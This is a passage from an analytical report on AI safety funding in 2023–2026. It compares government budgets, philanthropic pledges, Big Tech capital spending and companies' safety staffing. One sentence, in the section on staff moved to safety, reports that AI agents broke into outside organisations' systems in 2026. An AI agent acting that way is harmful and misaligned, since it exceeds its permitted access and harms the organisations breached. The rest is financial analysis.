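Estimates also differ in whose money they count. A second, rougher table on the same page as the 2024 figures reaches $189m a year. That total includes $30m of spending by AI companies, which most other estimates leave out, and $30m for FLI. The FLI figure assumes that a $600m cryptocurrency gift would fetch $300m and that the institute would spend it evenly over ten years. According to the same page, FLI was unlikely to give away anything close to $30m in 2024. The table lists the Long-Term Future Fund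 at only $2m because it excludes the fund's money from Open Philanthropy. Most of the rest of the total is presumably for Open Philanthropy itself. According to its note, the table does not account for uncertainty.

Longterm Wiki gives another total, $120m to $150m a year, though its parts add up to $120m to $140m. About half of that is $65m for Coefficient Giving, which is well under half of what Coefficient Giving committed in 2024. This total agrees with the 2024 table, but both seem to rely on the same undercount of Coefficient Giving, so they shouldn't be counted as independent estimates.

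Regranting can also cause double counting. Tallinn, Moskovitz and the Long-Term Future Fund all pay into Lightcone Commons, a new grant round expected to distribute $20m in 2026. The bulletin lists that $20m alongside the contributors' own totals, with a note that some money appears in more than one row. This overlap is small, since the $20m is about 1% of the year's expected total.

### The OpenAI Foundation's pledges

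The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, has made the largest pledge that mentions AI safety but has so far published very few safety grants. In autumn 2025 it committed $25 billion to health research and "AI resilience", its term for reducing the risks of the technology. In December 2025, The Hill's *OpenAI awards $40.5M to a wide range of nonprofits* noted that the foundation had not said how quickly it would spend the money. Taylor, in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, later promised at least $1 billion over the year from March 2026, across several programmes. The $1 billion includes early spending from the $25 billion but also covers jobs and community programmes, which the larger pledge does not mention. The foundation gave $7.6 million in 2024, according to Griffin (2026) in *OpenAI Foundation Pledges $1 Billion in Grants*.

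The foundation has since put figures on parts of the $1 billion:

| Programme | Sum | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Economic disruption from AI | $250m | Initial pledge |
| AI resilience | Over $130m | Grants still being finalised in June 2026 |
| Public health data | Over $125m | First group of recipients chosen |
| Life sciences, including Alzheimer's disease | $100m | Grants announced in April 2026 |
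| Community non-profits | $50m | 163 recipients named in October 2026 |

The first row comes from Quartz (2026), the third from Mahajan and Trefethen's *Public Data for Health* (2026), and the last from the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026). AI resilience makes up about a fifth of the $655m in the table. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba divides that programme into biosecurity, cyber defence, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. Only model safety clearly fits the narrow definition, although some of the biosecurity and cyber work may concern threats from AI itself. If the four subjects received equal shares, model safety would get about $32m.

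The bulletin's estimate of $250m for 2026 is apparently a quarter of the $1 billion. It also describes the $130m as grants the foundation has already made, but Zaremba wrote only that the foundation was working to finalise them. At the end of September, the OpenAI Foundation still linked to his June essay as its latest news on AI resilience and gave no list of recipients. The amount paid to model safety in 2026 is therefore most safely recorded as unknown, with $250m as a generous upper limit.

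The bulletin's figure of zero for 2025 may be slightly too low. According to Kindora's *Apply for Support for Community-Led Hackathons*, an entry in a grants database, OpenAI's non-profit gave the University of California, Berkeley, and Carnegie Mellon University $950,000 each that year for research on controlling very capable AI.

### Fortunes from AI companies

Anthropic's stock market debut in November 2026 could produce more money for charity, but no one has yet said how much of it will go to AI safety. The company's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the IPO price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press story. Anthropic plans to put 5% of its shares, worth $75 billion at the debut valuation of $1.5 trillion, into a Public Benefit Fund. With a programme that matches employees'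 donations, about a fifth of the company's shares would go to public purposes, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*.

None of this counts as AI safety money yet, and the fund needs shareholders' approval. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) mentions donations to non-profits, direct payments to particular groups and help for workers whom AI displaces, while safety research stays inside the company. Anthropic will own the fund outright as a limited liability company. An American private foundation has to pay out roughly 5% of its assets each year, which would be $3.75 billion on $75 billion, but a limited liability company has no minimum. It also doesn't have to file public tax returns, according to The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude*, though Anthropic has promised to report on the fund's activities.

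Employees could start giving sooner than the company, but many can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. If the co-founders gave 1% of their pledge to AI safety over ten years, they would give $112m a year, more than every donor except Coefficient Giving gave in 2025. Coefficient Giving says it is expanding its grantees now partly so that they can use later donations well.

The older donors also have ties to the industry. Moskovitz and Tallinn were early investors in Anthropic. Moskovitz and Tuna moved their stake into a non-profit in 2025 so that they would not profit from it personally. The older donors' foundations may have other assets, but a fall in the value of AI companies would hurt several of the field's main funders at the same time as it made new donors poorer.

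### What donors fund and governments don't

Governments mostly pay for testing and for research with defined outputs, while donors also cover organisations' general running costs. Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* records a two-year grant of $11.5m in general support for that think tank, whose work on safety institutes is the source of some comparisons earlier in this report. A government can fund research on its own policies, but it will rarely fund a group to campaign for policies it opposes. Tallinn's priorities for SFF include data-centre certification, speed limits on AI development and off-switches, and no safety institute has a budget to campaign for any of these.

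Donors have also paid to train people. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* highlights MATS, a research training programme that admits 4% to 7% of applicants and reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Governments fund doctorates, but these take years and seldom lead so reliably to a particular field. The 80% figure is self-reported, though, and people who win places on such a selective course might well have found these jobs without it.

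Donors fund some subjects because they are too strange or too early for a government ministry. Macroscopic funds work on AI welfare, the question of whether AI systems could have interests that people should respect, and Longview runs a fund for it. Other donors specialise in small, fast grants. Manifund made 234 grants in 2025 totalling $6m, an average of about $26,000, some of them within days. Larger grants can also be quick. Coefficient Giving approved $10m for Jacob Tsimerman's institute, which will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety, 12 days after first speaking to him. By comparison, the UK institute's Alignment Project took about seven months from launch to its first awards.

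Coefficient Giving can make grants quickly because a typical one now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. It has about 70 staff working on AI safety and $1 billion to commit, so each would be responsible for roughly $14m a year. A public funder that chose projects this way would struggle to justify its decisions to auditors. A donor risks only its own money, so it can accept more failures to back good teams earlier, but applicants it rejects have no right of appeal and few other places to seek funding.

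### Dependence on a few donors

In 2025 Coefficient Giving supplied about 70% of the philanthropic money in the table. If it had halved its giving, the field would have lost about $175m, more than the $148m that all the other donors gave combined. Its share in 2026 will be between 56% and 80%, depending on how much of their planned funding the other donors actually give.

AI safety lost a major donor when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the main backers of effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations to wherever they do the most good and that has funded much AI safety work. A court later sentenced him to 25 years in prison for fraud. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs an animal charity in the same movement, told the Associated Press that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on any one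 funder. AI safety groups could hardly have followed that advice in 2025, when they had only one large funder.

Concentrated funding also influences which research gets done. Sarah Wolfolds, who studies non-profits at Cornell, told The New Indian Express that charities tend to change their programmes to suit whoever has money, so other causes can suffer. In AI safety, a researcher who thinks Coefficient Giving has the wrong priorities must persuade a much smaller donor or a government. This is a good argument for public grants, even smaller ones, because officials and outside reviewers choose by different criteria. However, a large specialist donor can compare proposals across the whole field, and its staff probably know more about AI safety than most public reviewers.

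Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in July 2026 that he did not expect the organization to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role" in future. Whether that proves true for AI safety depends mostly on the new donors. The gifts they choose will add independence only if the donors disagree with one another, and many of Anthropic's founders and staff have close ties to effective altruism.

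### Did public money replace, follow or draw in private gifts?

The totals show no sign that public money has replaced private giving. Coefficient Giving doubled its commitments in 2025 and is on course to nearly triple them in 2026. SFF's giving fell by more than a third in 2024 but was higher in 2025 than in 2023. Donors might have given even more without the institutes, and the totals can't rule that out. But Coefficient Giving attributes its growth to faster progress in AI, shorter forecast timelines and the prospect of new donors, and doesn't mention government budgets.

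The evidence that governments followed philanthropy is stronger. Donors had funded the field for years before the institutes hired from it and bought services from its organisations. FAR.AI leads the group testing for weapons risks under the EU's €1.8m contract. In September 2025 it received $28.7m over three years from Open Philanthropy, according to Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI*. The grant comes to about $9.6m a year for its research team, a governance team and a fellowship programme. The EU is therefore buying expertise that a donor helps to fund, and its €1.8m would probably buy less from a contractor without donor funding.

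Some public programmes have attracted private gifts. Open Philanthropy gave $5m to NSF's programme, and charities gave undisclosed sums to the Alignment Project. Even if those sums came to several million pounds, joint programmes would account for a small fraction of what donors have spent since 2023. Donors mostly fund projects directly, and those who want to influence a subject quickly have little reason to go through a public process.

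Private money can also draw people away from public bodies. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160m, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, previously the UK institute's chief scientist. At the 2026 exchange rate, the grant is worth about £119m, almost exactly what the British government added to the whole institute's funding that October. Alignment research may benefit, since Irving's team will have more money for it than the institute could provide. But the institute has to replace a senior scientist while donors are encouraging their grantees to raise salaries.

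Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and that its own growth is limited mainly by staff time. If so, extra money from any source will partly go to higher pay for existing AI safety researchers, and a rise in philanthropic spending may reduce what a public budget can buy. Training new researchers would ease the shortage, but people who start a course in 2026 will not be ready to lead a testing team for several years.

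## What AI companies spend on infrastructure and on safety

The companies that compete with safety institutes and charities for researchers spend most of their money on chips and data centres. Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Microsoft and Meta expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion on these and other long-lived assets in 2026. Anthropic, which mostly rents its computing, had running costs of about $34.5 billion in the first nine months of the year. Companies' spending on safety is much harder to establish, because their accounts don't separate it from other research.

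### Capital expenditure from 2023 to 2026

The four companies' combined capital expenditure has grown almost fivefold in three years.

| Year | Combined total | Change on the year before | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | About $150bn | – | Companies' annual reports |
| 2024 | About $250bn | Up by two-thirds | Derived from 2026 spending |
| 2025 | About $410bn | Up 64% | Financial Times count |
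| 2026 | $720bn to $740bn | Up 76% to 80% | Company forecasts, October 2026 |

The 2024 figure comes from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), which reports that the four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or 84% of what they spent in all of 2024. Totals differ by several billion dollars depending on whether they include finance leases, which are long rentals that accountants treat like purchases.

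The companies raised their forecasts during 2026 by more than they had spent in half of 2023:

| Company | Forecast in January | Forecast in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200bn | $220bn |
| Alphabet | $175bn to $185bn | $195bn to $205bn |
| Microsoft | Over $140bn (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170bn |
| Meta | $115bn to $135bn | $135bn to $145bn |
| Total | Over $640bn | $720bn to $740bn |

EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026) gives the same total. The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* gives a slightly higher total of $750 billion and reports that Microsoft kept its forecast unchanged. Fitzgerald says that Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion because other companies delivered capacity late. Without that cut, the top of the range would be $745 billion, which rounds to $750 billion.

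The companies had spent over $515 billion by the end of September, so to meet their forecasts they would need to spend at least another $205 billion or so in the last quarter, about as much as in the third. All have indicated that spending will rise again in 2027, and Fitzgerald expects a combined $1 trillion unless the industry deliberately slows down. The spending is already straining their finances. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each spent more cash than their businesses generated in the third quarter, and The Business Times reports that the big technology companies are borrowing and selling shares to pay for the expansion.

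### How much of it is for AI

The Business Times describes the whole $750 billion as spending on AI, but the total includes other things, such as Amazon's warehouses and delivery vehicles. Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud business, accounted for 65% of Amazon's spending in the third quarter ($51.1 billion of $78.7 billion). If that proportion holds all year, about $77 billion of Amazon's spending will be outside the cloud business, and at most 90% of the four companies' total can be for AI. The true AI share is lower, because cloud customers also use the companies' data centres for ordinary databases and websites.

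Another estimate uses 2023 spending as a baseline, because the boom in generative AI had barely affected construction by then. If the companies still spend $150 billion a year on things other than AI, about $580 billion of the 2026 total, or 80%, is for AI. This estimate is too low if much of the 2023 spending was already for AI, and too high if spending on ordinary cloud computing has grown since. Around 80% is a reasonable working figure, but none of the forecasts above separates AI from other spending.

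Most of the money buys equipment that wears out or becomes obsolete quickly. Google said that about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years. The other 35% went on data centres, which have useful lives of seven to 40 years. If all four companies divided $730 billion in this way, and the data centres lasted 20 years on average, the assets bought in 2026 would at first add about $92 billion a year to the companies' costs, including $79 billion for servers and networks. This annual charge is more comparable to a research budget than the $730 billion is, though it covers only one year's purchases.

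Capital expenditure also leaves out some construction. Meta owns 20% of data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that should cost $41 billion, and it will rent the finished buildings from 2028 and 2029. Google had signed contracts for $924 billion of future purchases and $152 billion of leases and other obligations that had not yet begun. These contracts will appear as spending in later years, so adding them to the 2026 forecast would overstate that year's spending.

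### What OpenAI and Anthropic spend

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing, so their spending appears mainly as operating costs.

| Figure | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's costs, 2025 | $34bn | Audited, but leaked |
| Anthropic's operating expenses, 2025 | Over $12bn | Press report of the annual figure |
| Anthropic's operating expenses, January to September 2026 | $34.5bn | Published by the company, unaudited |
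| Computing and infrastructure within that sum | $18.8bn | Published by the company, unaudited |
| Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases, November 2026 | $900.9bn | Contracts for future years |

OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 show revenue of $13.07 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. The journalist Ed Zitron obtained the accounts and the Financial Times verified them, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by Cape Fear Advisors. OpenAI has filed confidentially for a stock market listing but postponed the listing to 2027, so it has not had to publish equivalent figures for 2026.

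Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026, before its own listing. Its operating expenses rose from $10.6 billion in the second quarter to $17.5 billion in the third (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). If they stayed at the third-quarter level, the company would spend about $52 billion in all of 2026, more than four times as much as in 2025.

Computing costs make up more than half of these expenses. Periodista Digital's *Anthropic se prepara para salir a bolsa tras crecer un 1200 %* (2026) puts them at $18.81 billion for the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic had spent $8.95 billion of that by June, which leaves about $9.9 billion for the third quarter. Around half of the quarter's computing bill was for capacity rented at short notice, at much higher prices than Anthropic pays under long contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m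 Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Another $2.0 billion of the quarter's expenses was a non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. Some of those donations may go to AI safety groups, but they would count as philanthropy.

Anthropic spends most of its computing budget on research and development. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, the company spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. Serving paying customers cost $2.38 billion of that, or 27%, and free use of its Claude models cost at most $640 million. The remaining $5.93 billion or more went on training new models, research and the company's internal use of Claude. The last two figures are estimates, because Anthropic runs its computers as a single shared pool and doesn't disclose how it divides them.

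Headline net losses are a poor measure of spending. Anthropic lost $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, but about $94 billion of this was an accounting charge. Investors held notes they could exchange for shares, and as Anthropic's valuation rose, the company had to record the increase in the notes' value as a loss. Its operating loss was $1.26 billion.

Anthropic's costs will rise further under contracts it has already signed. It has $900.9 billion of commitments, of which $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). That is about $5.9 billion a month, while its computing bill in the third quarter was about $3.3 billion a month. Much of the rest is due over the years to 2045, and Anthropic could cancel some of it. Either side can leave its contract with SpaceXAI,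 worth up to $120.5 billion, with 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in early 2027.

### Why the two kinds of spending overlap

Adding developers' rent to cloud companies' capital expenditure counts the same computing twice. Suppose a cloud company buys $6 billion of servers that last six years and rents them all to a developer for $1.5 billion a year. The cloud company reports capital expenditure of $6 billion in the first year, and the developer reports operating costs of $9 billion over the six years. Adding the two gives $15 billion, but the developer's $9 billion already covers the servers, along with the cloud company's electricity, staff and profit.

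Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, rent computers to it and resell its models, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. They also compete with it. Amazon provided $6.2 billion through convertible notes, and Anthropic has agreed to pay Amazon at least $110 billion for computing by 2036, so some of Amazon's investment comes back to it as rent. Anthropic spent about $3 billion in the first half of 2026 on marketing and on fees to partners, including the cloud platforms that resell Claude.

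The overlap is large for Anthropic but small for the cloud companies. Anthropic has promised at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, a total of about $276 billion, or 31% of its commitments. Spread evenly over each contract, the payments come to about $34 billion a year. That is nearly as much as Anthropic's total operating expenses for the first nine months of 2026, but only about 5% of the four companies' capital expenditure for the year.

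Most of Anthropic's other commitments are to suppliers outside the four large companies, such as the chip company Broadcom and the data centre operators Nscale and Lambda, so a count of AI infrastructure based only on the four leaves them out. The cleanest total would add up what all owners of data centres spend on building and equipping them, and exclude all rents. A comparison with an institute's running costs should still include a developer's rent.

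### What is known about safety teams

A company's safety spending goes mainly to staff and the computing they use. Outsiders have some old, incomplete counts of the staff and almost no information about the computing.

The best-known headcount is for OpenAI. In August 2024 Fortune reported an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had already left the company, that about 30 people there had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most work at a human level) and that only about 16 remained. The estimate is now more than two years old, and it excluded employees who make current products safer, for example by training models to refuse dangerous requests.

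*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, an independent count from September 2025, estimated that AI safety had about 1,100 full-time staff across companies, non-profits and universities, 600 of them in technical work. If half of the technical staff worked at companies and each cost $1 million a year, the companies would have spent about $300 million a year on them, excluding computing. Both assumptions are guesses. The count also depends on definitions, because an engineer who builds a filter for a commercial chatbot may or may not be included.

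One of the funding estimates in the previous section was based on the assumption that companies spent about $30 million a year on AI safety. At $500,000 per person, that would pay for 60 people and no computing. The figure may have been plausible for a few specialist teams in 2023, but it is almost certainly far too low for 2026, when a single developer spends billions of dollars on research computing.

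In a 2024 article in Science, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers cited an estimate that 1% to 3% of AI publications concerned safety. They called on companies and governments to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. The publication estimate is only a rough guide to companies' spending, because university papers make up much of the total and companies keep many of their results private. A theory paper may also cost a thousandth as much as a large training experiment.

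### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a safety research team called Superalignment, led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's co-founders. The team had four years to find ways of controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. OpenAI said it would dedicate 20% of the computing it had secured "to date" to this work over the same period.

OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing it had secured by mid-2023, spread over four years. Because OpenAI's computing has grown quickly, that fixed amount would have become a shrinking share of the total. For illustration, suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units by mid-2023. The team would get 20 units over four years, an average of five a year. If OpenAI was using 1,000 units a year by 2026, the team's share that year would be 0.5%. A promise of 20% of all future computing would have given it 200 units that year.

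OpenAI doesn't seem to have delivered even the smaller amount. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and reassigned its remaining members. Leike wrote that his team had been struggling to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly refused its requests for more chips. OpenAI had not published how it calculated the 20% or how much the team used, so outsiders could not check either account. Leike had a dispute with the company's leaders, but Fortune's sources also said the team was short of computing power.

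OpenAI had promised computing for a particular purpose over a particular period. Safety research may have continued in other teams after May 2024, but moving the staff into product and research groups made it impossible to track that computing. A useful promise would specify the amount of computing in chip-hours, the period and the kinds of work that count, and would let an auditor check the records.

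### Why companies' safety spending is hard to count

Anthropic's accounts divide its main costs into serving customers, research and development, and sales and marketing. Safety research falls under research and development, along with training new models. Even a company that wanted to publish a separate safety figure would have to decide what to include, because much safety work also improves the product.

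Safety spending is hard to separate from product spending, as reinforcement learning from human feedback shows. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the developer trains the original model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Researchers developed the method partly to make AI systems follow human intentions, but it also turned models that only continued text into assistants that millions of people pay for. A company could reasonably count all of the method's cost as safety research, or none of it.

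Similar doubts arise with newer work. Customers want AI agents that don't delete their files or leak their passwords, so a company would pay for some research on controlling agents even if it had no concern for public safety. Securing a model against theft keeps it away from criminals, but it also protects the company's most valuable asset. Testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon has much less commercial value and is the closest match to what safety institutes do. Additionality is the right test here too, but only the company could estimate what it would have spent anyway to improve its product, and it would have a stake in the answer.

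That interest depends on the audience. A company that faces new regulation benefits from a large figure for safety, while investors may see the same figure as a cost. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) examines the company's prospectus and argues that Anthropic plays down both the dangers of AI and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety in order to look like a normal company. A prospectus is a legal document with its own conventions, so it is weak evidence of what Anthropic spends, but it does suggest that companies are unlikely to give a generous figure in documents written for shareholders.

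The missing computing share matters more than the missing headcount. At the rate of the first half of 2026, Anthropic would spend about $11.9 billion a year on training, research and internal use. The table shows what its safety research would cost under invented computing shares and staff numbers, assuming each employee costs $1 million a year.

| Share of research computing used for safety | Computing | With 100 staff | With 300 staff |
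|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $119m | $219m | $419m |
| 5% | $593m | $693m | $893m |
| 20% | $2,372m | $2,472m | $2,672m |

Tripling the staff adds $200 million, while raising the share from 1% to 20% adds more than $2.2 billion. A company could therefore announce a much larger safety staff without spending much more on safety, or greatly increase its safety spending without announcing it by giving an existing team more chips.

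Delays also have a cost that no safety budget would include. Anthropic's revenue was about $5.7 billion a month in the third quarter. If a new model would add 10% to that, Anthropic would lose about $570 million in sales by holding the model back for a month of extra tests. Pausing a training run also saves little, because Anthropic owes Google and Amazon minimum payments whether or not it uses their computers. But Anthropic has more demand from customers than it can serve, so during a pause it could rent out the idle capacity, or use it for safety research at almost no extra cost.

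### Staff moved to safety after the incidents of 2026

After AI agents broke into outside organisations' systems in 2026, companies came under pressure to move people from building models to securing them. On the day Anthropic went public, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would have to direct its talent towards checking that its systems are safe "even more so than it has already", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He didn't specify a number of people, a share of computing or a date, so extra spending can't yet be estimated from his statement.

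Amodei also promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to train and release its models. Mowshowitz had read the prospectus as saying that the company would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did. Both can be true if Anthropic will delay an unsafe model on its own but will not otherwise let competitors get ahead. Only the delay of an unsafe model would then be a safety cost that Anthropic accepted alone.

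A lack of money is unlikely to limit Anthropic's safety work. The company had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and it expected about $79.4 billion more from selling shares. Rijo reports that Anthropic expects it "may imminently meet" the threshold in its safety policy for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. Crossing that threshold would bring extra safety requirements, and the reports that follow could show how many people and how much computing the company assigns to meeting them.

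## The ratios worked out

Governments worldwide budgeted about $200m for AI safety in 2026, counting safety institutes and research grants. Adding related cyber and biosecurity programmes and free model credits brings the total to about $550m. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta will spend about $730 billion on long-lived assets in the same year, or about $3,700 for every dollar of the $200m. That ratio is hard to interpret, and comparisons with developers' running costs, companies' own safety work and philanthropy give very different results.

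### The low total

The low total is the sum of institute budgets and safety grants for 2026, or for the financial year that overlaps it most. All amounts are in millions of US dollars.

| Item | How the yearly figure arises | Best estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | £60m for 2026–27 | 80 | 72–88 |
| Japan's institute | ¥8.8bn, all spent in 2026 | 59 | 20–64 |
| ARIA's Safeguarded AI | About £48m of safety research over four years | 16 | 10–20 |
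| US center | Appropriation for fiscal 2026 | 10 | 10–11 |
| EU AI Office | €5.5m for safety staff and €3m for testing contracts | 10 | 7–14 |
| Singapore's institute | S$10m | 8 | 0–8 |
| Canada's institute | C$10m | 7 | 7–9 |
| Australia's institute | A$7.5m | 5 | 3–5 |
| NSF grants | $15m of public money over about four years | 4 | 3–5 |
| South Korea, France, India and China | No figure; up to $5m each in the range | 0 | 0–20 |
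| Total | | 199 | 132–244 |

The ratios use exchange rates of $1.34 and ¥200 to the pound, as in earlier sections, and $1.19 to the euro, as in 2025. The Straits Times used a rate of S$1.71 to the pound in October 2026, which makes Singapore's S$10m about $8m. The Canadian and Australian rates, 72 and 66 US cents, are assumptions, but a 10% error in both would change the total by about $1m.

The UK institute's own grants don't appear separately because they come out of its budget. The estimate for the EU's contracts assumes they last three years. The British range allows for a 10% underspend or for overheads that other parts of the department pay. Singapore's low end is zero because the institute may already have spent its 2022 grant.

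Japan affects the range most. Its ¥8.8bn was a single supplementary budget, and spreading it over three years would cut the total by $39m. Contractors must deliver part of the work by March 2027, so most of the money probably belongs in 2026. The allowance for the last four countries is a guess, and China alone could exceed it if its laboratories' own safety research counted.

The total would reach either end of the full range, $132m to $244m, only if every error were in the same direction. If the errors are unrelated, some will cancel out, and the total probably lies between about $160m and $220m.

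Britain provides almost half of the low total and Japan 30%. The US government provides about 7%, although nearly all the leading developers are American.

### The high total

The high total also includes spending outside the narrow definition, and money the British government has promised but not yet paid. HM Treasury gave no time period for most of its October 2026 package, so the table assumes three years for each British sum and for the credits.

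| Addition | Yearly amount, $m |
|---|---|
| Extra money for the UK institute (£120m) | 54 |
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative (£165m) | 74 |
| National Cyber Shield and vulnerability centre (£130m) | 58 |
| National Agentic Security Unit (£40m) | 18 |
| LASR and ARIA's cybersecurity awards (about £20m) | 9 |
| The rest of NIST's AI programme | 45 |
| The EU AI Office's compliance unit (34 staff) | 6 |
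| Model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic (up to £200m, at list price) | 89 |
| All additions | 353 |
| High total, including the $199m | 552 |

No government will pay these sums in 2026, because most of the British money can't be paid out before 2027. The high total is better read as the yearly rate that existing promises imply. It would be about $700m if the October package ran for two years, and about $435m if it ran for five. The credits, at list price, make up a sixth of the high total. Valuing them at 30p in the pound, the hypothetical supplier's cost used earlier, would reduce it by $62m.

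The cyber figure may also be too low. Professional Security reports £154m in the Budget for cyber defences, £24m more than the two programmes in the table. The £154m most likely includes both programmes, in which case the missing £24m would add about $11m a year. If the £154m were entirely separate, it would add $69m a year.

The table also leaves out much of the AI package that ministers announced, which techUK puts at more than £700m in total. The omitted money goes to British AI companies, chip design, regional projects and similar aims.

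### Minutes of capital expenditure

Converting budgets into time makes a ratio of thousands to one easier to picture. If the four companies spend $725 billion in a year, which is within their forecast range, they spend about $1.38 million in each of the year's 525,600 minutes.

- The US center's $10m equals 7 minutes and 15 seconds of that spending.
- The UK institute's £60m, or $80.4m, equals 58 minutes.
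- The low total for the whole world equals about 2 hours and 24 minutes.
- The high total equals about 6 hours and 40 minutes.

The US center's budget stays the same while the four companies spend more, so it equals fewer minutes of their spending. According to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times report, the companies spent $113 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and $207 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The center's $10m equalled almost 12 minutes of spending at the first rate and 6 minutes 24 seconds at the second.

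### Four denominators

The next table shows four kinds of private spending divided by each of the two public totals. Each ratio is the number of private dollars per public dollar.

| Private spending in 2026 | Amount | Against the low total | Against the high total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four companies' capital expenditure | $730bn | 3,700 | 1,300 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's operating costs | At least $86bn | 430 | 160 |
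| Companies' own safety work | $0.3bn to $1.5bn | 1.5 to 7.5 | 0.5 to 2.7 |
| Philanthropic commitments | $1.25bn to $1.8bn | 6 to 9 | 2.3 to 3.3 |

The capital expenditure ratio could be from about 3,000 to 5,600, given the full range of the low total and of the companies' forecasts. It also depends on which companies are included. SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's AI business, plans to invest $88.1 billion in 2026, Finance.ua reports. Including all of that would raise the best estimate to about 4,100, though some of the money presumably pays for rockets and satellites.

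The $86 billion for developers combines Anthropic's projected costs for 2026, about $52 billion, with OpenAI's $34 billion for 2025, because OpenAI has published no costs for 2026. OpenAI's costs have almost certainly risen since 2025, which would make the true ratio higher. Including Google DeepMind and Meta would raise it further, but Alphabet and Meta don't report their AI research spending separately.

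The figure for companies' safety work is much less reliable. The low end is the earlier guess of $300m for about 300 technical staff, excluding computing. The high end assumes that Anthropic and OpenAI each use about $11.9 billion of computing a year for research and internal purposes, and that safety takes 5% of it. That comes to $1.2 billion, or about $1.5 billion with staff. If safety took 1%, the total would be about $540m. Governments may therefore spend anywhere from a seventh to two-thirds as much as companies on safety, and no published accounts can narrow that range.

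Philanthropy is the best documented of the four, but its figures are commitments, while the public ones are mostly annual budgets. Replacing Coefficient Giving's $1 billion of commitments with its estimated payments of $675m lowers the ratio of philanthropic to public money, on the narrow definition, from between 6 and 9 to between 4.6 and 7.4.

### Whether capital expenditure is a fair comparison

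Counting only the 80% or so of capital expenditure that is probably for AI lowers the ratio from 3,700 to about 2,900. Using the annual cost of the assets instead of their purchase price lowers it much further. The assets bought in 2026 will add about $92 billion to the annual cost, which gives a ratio of 460. But the companies are still using assets they bought earlier. If everything they bought from 2023 to 2026 wears out at the same rate, the annual cost is about $194 billion and the ratio is roughly 1,000.

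These corrections bring the ratio much closer to the 430 to 1 for developers' operating costs. Several hundred to one describes the difference in scale more fairly than several thousand to one.

Even that ratio doesn't measure a shortage of testing. An institute needs people who can design a test and a company that will let them run it, and neither need grows in step with the number of data centres. If Microsoft builds a second data centre to serve more users of the same model, the institute has no new model to test.

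The gap is much smaller when measured in staff. The UK institute has more than 100 technical staff, the EU's safety unit 38, Japan's institute 31, the US center perhaps 35 and Australia's perhaps 18, for a total of about 220. The earlier guess for companies' technical safety staff was 300, which gives a ratio of about 1.4 to one, compared with thousands to one for infrastructure spending. Both staff numbers are rough, because some of the Japanese and European staff don't test anything and the 300 comes from a count made in September 2025. But even if companies now had 1,000 such staff, the ratio would be less than five to one.

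The headcount overstates governments' position in one respect, because company researchers have far more computing and can study a model throughout its development. It also leaves out differences in pay and experience. Still, it suggests that hiring a few hundred people would change governments' position considerably, which is hard to see from a comparison with $730 billion.

### What an evaluation costs

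Testing budgets are still likely to grow, mainly because each evaluation is becoming more expensive. In April 2025 the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis reported that it had spent about $2,767 running seven standard tests on o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering. Evaluating GPT-4o, an earlier model that answers directly, had cost about $109. Reasoning models write much more text for each answer, and the tester pays for all of it.

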